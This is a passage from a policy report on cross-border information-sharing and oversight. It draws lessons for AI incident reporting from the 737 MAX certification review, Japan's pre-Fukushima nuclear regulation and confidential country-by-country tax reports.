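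Voluntary practice can also weaken the case for legislation. The clearest example is Teo's reply to the Singaporean MPs, which gave the companies' continuing cooperation as a reason for not requiring it. Developers make a related argument in Europe. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that in early September, while the Commission was questioning companies about the summer's hacking incidents, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were pressing for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight. They argued that industry practice changes quickly enough to keep up with the technology and could prevent a race to the bottom. They are probably right about the speed, but if industry also defines what counts as an incident, a regulator has much less basis for saying that a company should have reported one.

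At the October hearing in Sydney, OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they would welcome laws requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, and they acknowledged that notifying the authorities was at their discretion, CNA reported. Their support for such laws suggests that developers don't share information voluntarily only to avoid regulation. A legal duty would also benefit them in some ways. It would bind competitors that now report nothing, and it would keep a company from looking uniquely dangerous because it alone had disclosed a breach.

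OpenAI and Anthropic's support leaves the terms of the law open. The Forum, to which both belong, wants narrow definitions written with input from the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that allow thorough analysis. A law written on those terms could fail to cover the German wiki and allow another four-week delay like the one before the Medicare email. But the EU's code, which both companies have signed, already combines a quick first notice with a later account of the causes. If the companies mean what they told the MPs, they should have little trouble supporting a similar deadline in Australia.

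## Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX and the foreign regulators' review

An airliner crash becomes known even if the manufacturer doesn't report it, and the country where it happens has a treaty duty to investigate. The manufacturer also needs official approval for every model it sells. Foreign regulators therefore have far more to work with in aviation than in AI, yet regulators around the world still accepted the Boeing 737 MAX with a fatal flaw in its flight controls.

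### Who investigates and who approves

Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs civil aviation, puts the country where an accident happens in charge of the investigation. The home countries of the designer, manufacturer and airline can each appoint a representative to examine the evidence and comment on the draft report. The lead country should then publish a final report, within 12 months if possible. Investigators aim to prevent another accident and leave questions of blame to the courts.

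Until the report comes out, participants may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the lead country's consent. This is a form of originator control, but it mostly ends on publication.

The regulator in an aircraft manufacturer's home country certifies a new design, and under bilateral agreements regulators elsewhere largely accept its work, adding checks where they see a need. Repeating the whole process in every country would be wasteful, and most regulators don't have the engineers to do it. But foreign regulators then depend on the home regulator to act in their interest, and it applies its own view of how much risk is acceptable.

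### Two crashes and three days in March

The MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. To correct the effect on its handling, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without action by the pilots. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for the US Congress, explains how MCAS failed. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

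Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for handling the kind of failure that had occurred on the flight. Later that month its analysts estimated the risk at 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the FAA's limit. They expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if the software was not fixed. The FAA decided that the new procedure would contain the danger until July 2019, while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

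This case counts against optimism about information-sharing, because the FAA had a frightening estimate and the power to ground the aircraft, and still did too little. It did not yet fully understand MCAS, and received the complete details only in January 2019, but the estimate gave it reason to act. The cost of grounding the aircraft probably deterred it, and better information-sharing would not have reduced that cost. There is no public evidence that foreign regulators saw the estimate before the second crash. A US House committee made it public in December 2019.

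After the second crash, the main groundings came in this order:

| March 2019 | Regulators that acted |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU, among others |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

On 11 March, as China grounded the MAX, the FAA told foreign regulators that it expected to require design changes by April. The countries that grounded the aircraft first could act without a confidential warning because they could see that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, and each had legal power over its own airspace. Canada and the United States waited for satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths.

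Other countries had usually followed the manufacturer's home regulator in such matters. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Hart, 2019), Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, offered senators one explanation for the change. He said the FAA's two airliner groundings in the previous 40 years, in 1979 and 2013, involved purely mechanical faults. The MAX crashes involved the way pilots dealt with failing automation, so every country that trains and licenses pilots had a stake in the decision.

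### What the foreign regulators could see

In April 2019 the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Hart chaired it without pay from the FAA. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Ethiopia was not represented. The FAA chose staff who had not worked on the MAX's certification.

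Hart told the senators that no aviation regulator had ever volunteered for what was essentially an international peer review of its certification work and then published the result. Nuclear regulators already reviewed one another.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review team met in Seattle three times, for four weeks in all, and spent two of those weeks on certification records that Boeing held. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team's published findings, reports that American export controls kept some information from the team, as did Annex 13, because both crash investigations were still open and their participants had to keep information confidential. The team knew that Boeing might have briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but it did not get the contents of any such briefings.

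The FAA had also barred the team from assigning blame or advising on when the MAX should fly again. Boeing and the FAA could check the facts before publication. But members could make recommendations without first reaching agreement, so no one, including the American members, could veto a criticism.

### How the FAA lost sight of MCAS

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, with only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. Some of these were new to the job.

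The FAA first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing and later handed over more. It had initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for itself, but it delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced how a much more powerful system then got through:

1. Boeing analysed the safety of an early version of MCAS that worked only at high speed.
2. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The company considered high speed the critical case and did not update its safety assessment.
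3. The FAA certified a still later version. The team found no documented safety analysis of the software after the early one.
4. Boeing's draft manual for pilots lost its description of MCAS, so the FAA group that decides on pilot training did not fully understand the system.

Boeing's engineers also assumed that a pilot would recognise and correct a failure within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees a second, so they reasoned that it could move it only 1.08 degrees before the pilot stepped in. They treated repeated failures as no worse than a single one because they assumed the pilot would undo each movement. The review team found no studies behind the FAA guidance on reaction times. In both crashes, the pilots had to deal with several alarms at once.

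The reviewers objected that the FAA knew too little to check the work it delegated. They did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation regulators practise. They saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA, and found that company procedures discouraged those employees from speaking freely to FAA engineers. They thought closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

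They also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules in treating the MAX as a variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. This was arguably the most useful finding for legislators, because it pointed to a weakness in the rules that punishing violations would not fix.

The review team noticed the gap in the manual, but finding out whether anyone had lied was outside its remit. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge by admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two pilots whom prosecutors charged.

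### From the review to the 2020 Act

The team made 12 main recommendations and many supporting ones. In December 2020 the US Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which took up many of them. Section 121, which mentions the review by name, gave the FAA a year to tell Congress whether it accepted each recommendation. The FAA had to provide a plan and timetable for those it accepted and explain in detail why it rejected any others.

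The connection is clearest in section 117, on changes to existing aircraft designs, where the two documents often use nearly the same wording. Under both, regulators would look at changes from an "integrated whole aircraft system perspective". Elsewhere the connection is less clear, because both the team and American investigators had raised the problems the Act deals with.

| Section of the Act | What it requires | Link to the review |
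|---|---|---|
| 121 | An FAA answer to every recommendation | Names the review |
| 117 | Whole-aircraft assessment, defined terms, compulsory reviews during certification, records of agreements with manufacturers | Very similar wording |
| 115 | New safety assessments after significant design changes, with realistic pilot response times | Same problems, different wording |
| 107 | FAA approval of the manufacturer's authorised staff, and penalties for interfering with them | Same problem, stronger remedy |
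| 104 | A review of FAA expertise, and up to $27 million a year for three years to hire specialists | Similar to a recommendation on staffing |
| 102 | Safety management systems at manufacturers, with confidential reporting by employees | The review suggested such systems as one option |
| 116 | Better cockpit alerts | Cites the US accident investigation board instead |

Congress went beyond the review in some places. According to *Division V*, a summary by the Office of Senator Cantwell, Section 106 bars the FAA from delegating work on critical features such as flight controls until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Section 103 created a panel of 24 American experts, including union representatives, to examine Boeing's safety culture. Unlike the foreign regulators, the panel could enter Boeing's premises and inspect unredacted records if a majority thought it necessary.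 The FAA had to publish the panel's report within five days of receiving it.

In December 2022, however, Congress exempted two new versions of the MAX from the alerting rule in section 116, shortly before the rule would have blocked them, and required other safety improvements instead.

### Whistleblowers, records and two parties

The House ran its own inquiry for 18 months. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020), a report on an earlier version of the law, lists five hearings, two dozen official interviews and about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Its account of how the committee got the records mentions 12 request letters but no subpoenas, though the possibility of a subpoena probably encouraged replies. Many whistleblowers also approached the committee directly.

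These sources revealed things the foreign regulators could not. In October 2019 the committee obtained messages in which a Boeing technical pilot discussed misleading the FAA, and members questioned the company's chief executive about them at a hearing that month. The joint review had reported only "signs" of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general, another domestic overseer, later reported on a 2016 Boeing survey in which almost 40% of those employees said they had felt such pressure.

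Congress would very likely have passed some reform without help from abroad. The crashes had killed 346 people, eight of them American, and Congress had several domestic inquiries to draw on. But according to the committee's report, Republican members drew on the expert reviews, including the joint one, in their work on the bill, while Democratic members drew on an inquiry by Democratic staff. Members of both parties sponsored the bill, and the committee approved it by voice vote.

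The foreign regulators therefore seem to have supplied much of the technical content of section 117 and given Republicans a source of criticism other than the Democrats. Their independence probably helped, since a committee appointed by the transport secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective overall. This fits Putnam's account of the Bonn summit well, because the foreign contribution strengthened people in Washington who already had reasons to act.

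### Whether other regulators became more independent

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among aviation regulators. The findings had the most effect in Europe. Before the MAX entered service, the European regulator, EASA, had rightly recommended that Boeing submit an analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft. Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document, and EASA approved the MAX without insisting that Boeing submit it.

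After the crashes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) insisted on reviewing the redesign itself and flying its own tests. It let the MAX return to service on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA did, and added conditions, such as a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Its director said it would look more closely at American designs in future. EASA can sustain this scrutiny because it has its own engineers and certifies Airbus aircraft, which the United States wants to be able to accept easily in return.

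Indonesia and Ethiopia gained less. Indonesia kept the MAX grounded until December 2021, and Ethiopian Airlines resumed flights in February 2022. Both countries could choose when the aircraft returned to service, but neither could redesign MCAS or repeat the FAA's engineering work. FAA and EASA decisions still matter most for regulators of their size.

Indonesia's and Ethiopia's accident investigators had more independence than their regulators. Indonesia published its final report on 25 October 2019, within 12 months of the crash, and criticised both MCAS and its certification. Ethiopia sent its flight recorders to France instead of the United States. Its final report came out in December 2022. American investigators said it left out their comments on the crew's performance, so they published them separately. Outsiders could then compare the two versions, which they cannot do when governments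 disagree in a confidential exchange.

### The audits ICAO publishes

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for the Chicago Convention's standards, has audited national regulators since 1999. It checks whether a country has suitable laws, trained inspectors and working procedures, and scores it in areas such as airworthiness and accident investigation. Governments agreed in 2006 to make the results public.

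Thailand shows how publication can have an effect. ICAO found serious problems there in 2015 and publicly flagged the country that June. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines. The Thai government, which had an important tourist industry to protect, replaced its aviation regulator that year, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. Dai found that states often fail to use published evidence against one another, but Japan and South Korea used it quickly, perhaps because their own citizens were on the aircraft.

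The audits' effect across many countries is much harder to measure. Countries with high audit scores tend to have low accident rates, but richer countries usually have newer aircraft and better airports as well as better-funded regulators. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the audits prevent crashes.

The scores are also weak evidence about any particular aircraft. Indonesia's score rose from about 45% in 2014 to about 80% in 2017, a year before the Lion Air crash, and the United States had scored far above the world average. An auditor can confirm that a regulator has a procedure for delegating work without noticing that the regulator has lost track of one piece of software.

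### What would work for AI

Accident investigators depend on physical evidence, and the country where an aircraft crashes usually has most of it. But after the Medicare breach, OpenAI held the records that explained what its agent had been doing. An AI version of Annex 13 would therefore need to require developers to preserve such records and give them to investigators in the affected country. Otherwise, that country would lead the investigation with little evidence.

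The FAA had certified the MAX, so the foreign regulators on the joint review could also ask what the agency had known and why it had approved the aircraft. No American agency licenses frontier models, so a similar review of AI would have no approval decision to examine. Foreign experts could still review how well CAISI tests the models, which would go further than the AI institutes' joint work on methods.

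Grounding is the part of the aviation example that transfers least to AI. A government can keep an aircraft out of its airspace, and it can similarly restrict a commercial AI service. But banning OpenAI's products in Australia would not have kept out the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because that agent was not on sale anywhere.

The findings on delegation apply more directly to AI. Every AI regulator will have to rely on developers for much of its testing, and the AI Office's safety staff will have several companies to check at once. The history of MCAS suggests that they should ask each time whether the developer tested the version it is releasing or an earlier, weaker one. Developers now update their models every few months, so they could easily have tested an earlier version.

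Section 121 made a regulator answer published criticism, point by point, to the legislature. It would be simple to copy because it created no new right to secret information. A parliament could require its own AI regulator to reply to a foreign review in the same way, without any developer's consent.

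## Nuclear safety: warnings that reached Japan before Fukushima

Nuclear regulators were examining one another's work long before foreign aviation officials reviewed the 737 MAX. Chernobyl was the main reason. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced nothing until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By September governments had agreed on a treaty on early warning, and over the next two decades they and the industry added other exchanges:

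| Arrangement | What members share | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | News of an accident that could send significant radiation across a border | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and countries that might be affected |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Each government's report on its own rules and plants, every three years | Other member governments; many reports are public, but the debates on them are confidential |
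| IAEA reviews | Foreign experts' findings on a regulator or plant, at the government's invitation | The host government and usually, later, the public |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Findings on a plant by staff from other companies, and lessons from incidents | The operator; members share the general lessons |

Japan took part in all four. The early notification treaty applies only after an accident. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on themselves, as they do in the labour questionnaires that Ma studied. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fourth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2007), for instance, described nuclear safety in the United States, and other countries examined the report the following April. The convention requires each member to keep its regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear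 power, but it has no penalties.

The UN-linked IAEA also writes detailed safety standards. The Government of Japan's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, part of an official inquiry into Fukushima, points out that members may ignore these standards. IAEA reviews of plants have a sensible rule on publication. According to the cover of the IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2015), on a Japanese plant, the document becomes public within 90 days unless the government objects.

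### The review of 2007

Japan's regulator before the accident was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office wrote safety guides and checked NISA's licensing decisions.

At Japan's request, ten experts from nine countries, with IAEA staff, reviewed its nuclear regulatory system from 25 to 30 June 2007. Many people later remembered them as telling Japan to make its regulator independent. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), for example, said the IAEA had given this advice in 2007 and repeated it after the accident.

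The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (December 2007) is much milder. The reviewers called NISA "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency and suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly. They formally recommended clarifying how NISA's role differed from the Nuclear Safety Commission's. They also praised Japan for updating its legislation after incidents, and the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* mentioned this praise after the accident.

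The most useful warnings were in the technical chapters. The reviewers noted that no Japanese law dealt with accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, and that operators prepared for them voluntarily. They observed that people in Japan seemed to struggle to see the relevance of a foreign incident until something similar happened at a Japanese plant. They recommended that NISA use inspections and enforcement to make sure operators learned from experience abroad.

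Reviewers on such missions have reasons to be gentle. The host invites the team, which stays for a few days, and the IAEA describes the exercise as mutual learning and explicitly not an audit. The reviewers are also colleagues of the people they review. By 2011, the team's leader, the French regulator André-Claude Lacoste, was chairing the IAEA's commission on safety standards, where NISA's deputy head represented Japan.

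NISA stayed inside the ministry. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan complained that the review had been limited and that the government had not asked for the usual follow-up visit. The society contrasted this with Sweden, where, after an incident at the Barsebäck plant that harmed nobody, the head of the regulator asked outsiders to examine the agency's competence and then acted on their advice.

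Japan was slow to act on the advice about inspections. In 2007 Japanese law allowed inspections only at set times, and some of the inspectors' access beyond that relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended access at any time. Claims Journal (2016) reported that when an IAEA team returned in 2016, its leader, Philippe Jamet, repeated the recommendation, and a Japanese regulator admitted that the country had never acted on it. Parliament changed the law in 2017, and the new system started in April 2020, nearly 13 years after the first team's visit.

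### The American briefings

In February 2002, five months after the attacks of 11 September, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to improve their security. Section B.5.b of the order covered fires and explosions of the kind a large airliner crash might cause, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Potential insider threat against Japanese nuclear facilities*. By 2006 the NRC expected every plant to be ready for a total loss of power. Each had to keep portable batteries and compressed air, write procedures for operating vent valves and cooling systems by hand, and train staff to use them.

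NISA sent officials to the United States for briefings on B.5.b in 2006 and 2008. It did not tell the operators or the other Japanese bodies responsible for nuclear policy, according to Asahi Shimbun's *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut almost all power at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Just after midnight the plant's manager told staff to prepare to release pressure from reactor 1. They opened the valves more than 14 hours later, about an hour before a hydrogen explosion wrecked the building. A TEPCO official told Asahi Shimbun that a fully prepared company would not have needed to start by discussing how to open the vents.

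The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed on the B.5.b measures and TEPCO had adopted them. This is more convincing for reactors 2 and 3 than for reactor 1. By TEPCO's analysis, fuel damage began about three hours after the tsunami in reactor 1, 43 hours after in reactor 3 and 76 hours after in reactor 2. Portable batteries would have had to work almost at once to save reactor 1, but there was time to use them on the other two. The batteries would also have had to survive the tsunami, which swept away vehicles and heavy machinery.

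NISA official Tatsuya Taguchi explained the agency's silence by saying that the Americans had forbidden the visitors to take notes, given them nothing in writing and barred them from telling outsiders, including the plants' operators. The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies* (2012) reports that NISA kept to these terms. On this account, the NRC was partly at fault because it had applied originator control to information that was useful only to people who ran reactors. The NRC had a reason for secrecy, since the guidance described how a plant might fail under attack. But a list of batteries and air bottles is much less sensitive than the scenario behind it, and the NRC released part of the guidance a few months after the accident.

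Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Former NISA officials told Asahi Shimbun that the agency had considered how to apply B.5.b in Japan but had told nobody because it did not regard a total power failure as an imminent threat. Some of the information was also public. TEPCO's *B.5.ｂはどうしたら知り得たか？* (2012), a paper on how the company could have found out about B.5.b, concludes that careful attention to foreign safety work might have been enough. An English version, TEPCO (2012), lists an entry of 10 April 2008 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, about a rule on coping with the loss of large areas of a plant.

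NISA could also have required the equipment without saying where the idea came from. On 30 March 2011, 19 days after the tsunami, its ministry told every operator to obtain mobile power supplies and pumps.

In December 2006 Hidekatsu Yoshii, a Communist member of the lower house who had studied nuclear engineering, submitted written questions about what would happen if an earthquake cut off a plant's outside power and its backup generators failed. He cited a recent failure at Forsmark in Sweden. The government answered that the same thing would not happen in Japan because its reactors had a different design. NISA received its first American briefing that same year. Yoshii had no way of knowing that the ministry's own regulator had heard, or was about to hear, how another country was preparing for the danger he had asked about.

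### The commission's explanation

Japan's parliament, the Diet, created its own inquiry by a law of 30 October 2011. It was the first independent commission the Diet had set up. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired the commission, and its members interviewed 1,167 people. It published its findings on 5 July 2012 in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012).

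The commission blamed "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It had a good deal of evidence:

- Regulators had told operators that they need not plan for a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification.
- NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA gave no specific instructions, published nothing about its assessments and kept no records of them.
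- TEPCO privately moved its deadline for checking the plant against new earthquake guidelines from June 2009 to January 2016, and NISA did not stop it.
- When regulators began moving towards compulsory measures against severe accidents in 2010, the companies lobbied them through their trade federation to slow down.

NISA ignored several requests for evidence about the first of these. The commission got it by using the Diet's legal power to demand documents.

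Capture gave NISA a reason to forget the briefings, but there were other causes. The 2007 reviewers had noted that the government moved officials to new jobs every two or three years, so those who heard the first briefing may have left before the second. The commission thought that NISA's lack of expertise had made it easier to capture. American companies put pressure on their regulator too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Document Details the Secret History of Nuclear Industry Stonewalling After 9/11* describes how, after the NRC's commissioners decided to require extra power supplies at certain reactors, the industry's lobby group asked to meet them privately. The critics infer that the industry won that argument. But the industry did not stop the NRC from requiring B.5.b, whereas a later NRC comparison found that Japanese rules apparently covered neither total power failures nor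 terrorist attacks.

The commission's account suggests that information given only to a captured regulator strengthens nobody. B.5.b supports this well, because NISA had the information and its ministry could make operators act on it, as the order of 30 March shows. Cases like this damage the optimists' argument most. This one also fits Fang and Stone's prediction that warnings achieve little where domestic experts favour inaction, although the reason was different. NISA thought the Americans' problem did not apply to Japan, though it does not seem to have doubted what they said.

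Other people in Japan might have used the same warning. Yoshii could have raised it with ministers. The governors of prefectures with nuclear plants had more leverage, because companies customarily seek their consent before restarting a reactor. Fukushima's governor, for example, had held up TEPCO's plans after a scandal in 2002. A short public statement that American plants now had to prepare for a total loss of power would have given them grounds to ask why Japanese plants did not have to.

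### How reformers used foreign evidence

Information from abroad did strengthen Japanese overseers after the accident, when it reached more of them. An official at Japan's Atomic Energy Commission learned from a former chairman of the US NRC about the briefings NISA had received. Asahi Shimbun published the story in January 2012, and six months later the parliamentary commission used it as evidence of NISA's attitude to foreign knowledge.

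The commission also measured Japan against foreign practice. It sent three teams overseas and took evidence from American, French, Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian experts. Many of its criticisms were comparisons with other countries, such as its finding that Japan's measures against severe accidents were practically ineffective beside theirs. Without these comparisons, TEPCO could have argued more easily that it had done what any careful company would do.

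The commission's recommendations came too late to shape the law that created Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The Diet passed it on 20 June 2012, 15 days before the commission reported, although the commission's hearings had been public for months and may have influenced the politicians. There is a stronger case for crediting the IAEA, whose experts called for an independent regulator in the spring of 2011. The law also requires the NRA to take account of established international standards. The NRA opened in September 2012, outside the industry ministry. In July 2013, seven years after NISA first heard about B.5.b, the NRA made preparations for severe accidents compulsory, including for the deliberate crash of an aircraft.

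The commission had more influence on the Diet's own role. It recommended a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the regulator, and the lower house created a committee on nuclear power in January 2013. The law also requires the cabinet to tell the Diet each year what it has done in response to the commission's report.

The IAEA returned to Japan for a review mission from 10 to 22 January 2016, according to its *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). The team found that the NRA had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence before further reactors restarted, according to FluxEnergie's *IAEA Mission Says Japan’s Regulatory Body Made Fast Progress, Sees Challenges Ahead*. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* adds that the team wanted the NRA and the operators to encourage a more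 questioning attitude among their staff. This time Japan accepted a follow-up visit, which the IAEA described in its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020).

The IAEA had also called NISA effectively independent, so its praise for the NRA's independence needs other support, and the NRA's decisions provide some. In November 2024 the NRA refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first refusal under the 2013 rules. Some critics now think the NRA is too strict, a criticism nobody made of NISA. A ten-year review of the accident published by the International House of Japan (2026) quotes George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, as saying that the NRA is "really killing the industry".

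### What operators tell only each other

The world's nuclear operators set up WANO in 1989. They borrowed much of its method from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American companies had created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Both organizations send teams of experienced staff to review other companies' plants, and both keep the results from the public because, they say, people are franker in private.

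The 2007 review of Japan contains some evidence for this. Japanese operators had just agreed to report incidents to an industry database at a much lower threshold than the law set for reports to the regulator, NISA. The industry therefore learned of many small faults that NISA did not.

However, confidentiality did not make the companies frank about serious matters. In March 2007 the operator of the Shika plant admitted hiding a 1999 incident in which control rods slipped out of a reactor during a shutdown and started an unplanned chain reaction. Control rods had also slipped at other Japanese plants, first in 1978, and the operators had not warned one another. WANO had existed for a decade when the Shika incident happened. The operator admitted it during an investigation that the industry ministry had ordered across the whole power sector, so compulsion led to a disclosure that a private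 channel had not.

The regulator also learned of problems from employees, whose reports had exposed falsified data at TEPCO. The 2007 reviewers commended the system for receiving such reports. In the system's early days, however, officials had given the company the name of one of the first informants.

Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, and its technical support body could not see what WANO and INPO sent to Japanese operators. IAEA reviewers considered this loss of information to regulators a concern in every country with nuclear plants. The support body did receive reports from the IAEA's own incident system and copied them onto CDs for the operators, but few people at the companies seem to have used them.

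The American arrangement works better, mainly because of the NRC. INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. But INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner, whose two most senior executives left the following year. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a history of INPO in 1994, concluded that the institute's influence depended on companies' fear of the NRC.

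NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations of plants but do not normally keep copies, and the public cannot read them. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for reports on significant incidents that INPO had given the agency voluntarily and in confidence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them, partly because companies might otherwise stop supplying them. People who live near an American plant need these reports less than most, since the NRC publishes its own inspection findings and the incident reports that operators must file by law. INPO also chooses to publish some of its work, including a study of the Fukushima accident from which the Diet's commission adapted a plan of the site.

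The AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum have an information exchange much like WANO's, but the United States has no AI regulator with the NRC's powers. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring AI developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, a rule modelled partly on the American nuclear rules. In light of B.5.b, it would be prudent to also send the reports to a body outside that agency's ministry, such as a parliamentary committee, even if that body received only a summary without the details an attacker could use.

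## Corporate tax: reports exchanged in confidence and reports made public

Large multinationals, like frontier developers, know far more about their own affairs than any single government does. Rules that took effect in 2016 require them to give tax authorities a country-by-country breakdown of their business, which the authorities exchange in confidence. European banks were already publishing similar reports, and most other large companies operating in the EU have to start by the end of 2026. Researchers can therefore compare the effects of confidential and public reporting.

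The reports are meant to expose profit shifting, in which a company records profits in low-tax countries instead of where it does its business. For example, a subsidiary in a tax haven might own a group's patents and charge the group's French factory a large fee to use them, which reduces the taxable profit in France. A French inspector with only the French accounts can see the fee, but not that the subsidiary has three employees. *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026) cites an estimate that companies shift about $850 billion of profit to tax havens each year.

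### What a company files and where the report goes

The OECD designed the system, which is called country-by-country reporting. It works in five steps:

1. *Which companies file.* A multinational group, meaning a parent company with its subsidiaries, must file if its revenue is at least €750 million a year. The OECD expected this threshold to exempt 85–90% of groups but still cover about 90% of corporate revenue.
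2. *What they state.* For each country, the group gives its revenue, pre-tax profit, tax paid and owed, number of employees, capital, retained earnings and tangible assets, according to the OECD. It also lists the companies it has there.
3. *Where they file.* The parent normally sends one report to the tax authority in its home country.
4. *Who gets a copy.* That authority passes the report on automatically to other countries where the group operates. As the OECD's *BEPS Action 13 on Country-by-Country Reporting* explains, each recipient needs a suitable treaty, its own reporting law and rules to keep the reports confidential.
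5. *What a recipient may do with it.* Tax officials can use a report to choose which companies to audit, or for statistics. They may not calculate a tax bill from the report alone, according to CMS Law-Now's *Appropriate Use of Country-by-Country Reports* (2017).

Countries first exchanged the reports in June 2018. By September 2025 there were more than 4,900 links between pairs of countries, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025). A host state that meets the conditions gets the report every year without relying on the company's goodwill, whereas Australia had to rely on OpenAI's. But a country that cannot guarantee secrecy gets nothing from the exchange, however much tax it may be losing. Tax Research UK's *The OECD attaches almost impossible conditions to country-by-country reporting* (2015) called the conditions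 "nigh on absurd".

### Whether parliaments may see what tax authorities exchange

Many tax treaties follow Article 26 of the OECD's model convention, which limits exchanged information to people who assess, collect or enforce taxes, decide appeals, or oversee that work. The OECD added oversight bodies in 2005, reversing a rule that had excluded them, according to its *Commentary on Article 26 Concerning the Exchange of Information*. Bodies that supervise a tax authority may therefore see what it receives from abroad, unless the treaty excludes them.

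It is less clear whether parliaments count as oversight bodies. The commentary says these bodies include authorities that supervise tax officials "as part of the general administration of the Government", which sounds more like a finance ministry than a legislature. The United States has taken a broader view in at least one treaty. *Senate Executive Report 113-7* includes a Treasury explanation of an agreement with Switzerland, under which Congress's tax committees and its audit office may see exchanged information, but only to oversee how the government administers American tax law. For instance, a committee could check whether officials had ignored a Swiss warning, but it could not simply publish the warning.

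Journalists and campaign groups have no such access. Freedom of information laws do not override the treaty. A government also needs the supplier's permission to use the information for anything other than tax, which is a form of originator control. However, information becomes public if someone uses it in open court.

The OECD's *Update to the Commentary on Article 26* (February 2024) clarifies that secrecy also covers statistics and notes based on exchanged information. Under the update, a government may release these only if they identify no taxpayer and it has first agreed with the sending country that publication would not harm tax administration. An MP who asks how many companies a tax authority has investigated because of foreign reports might therefore have to wait for other governments to agree before getting an answer.

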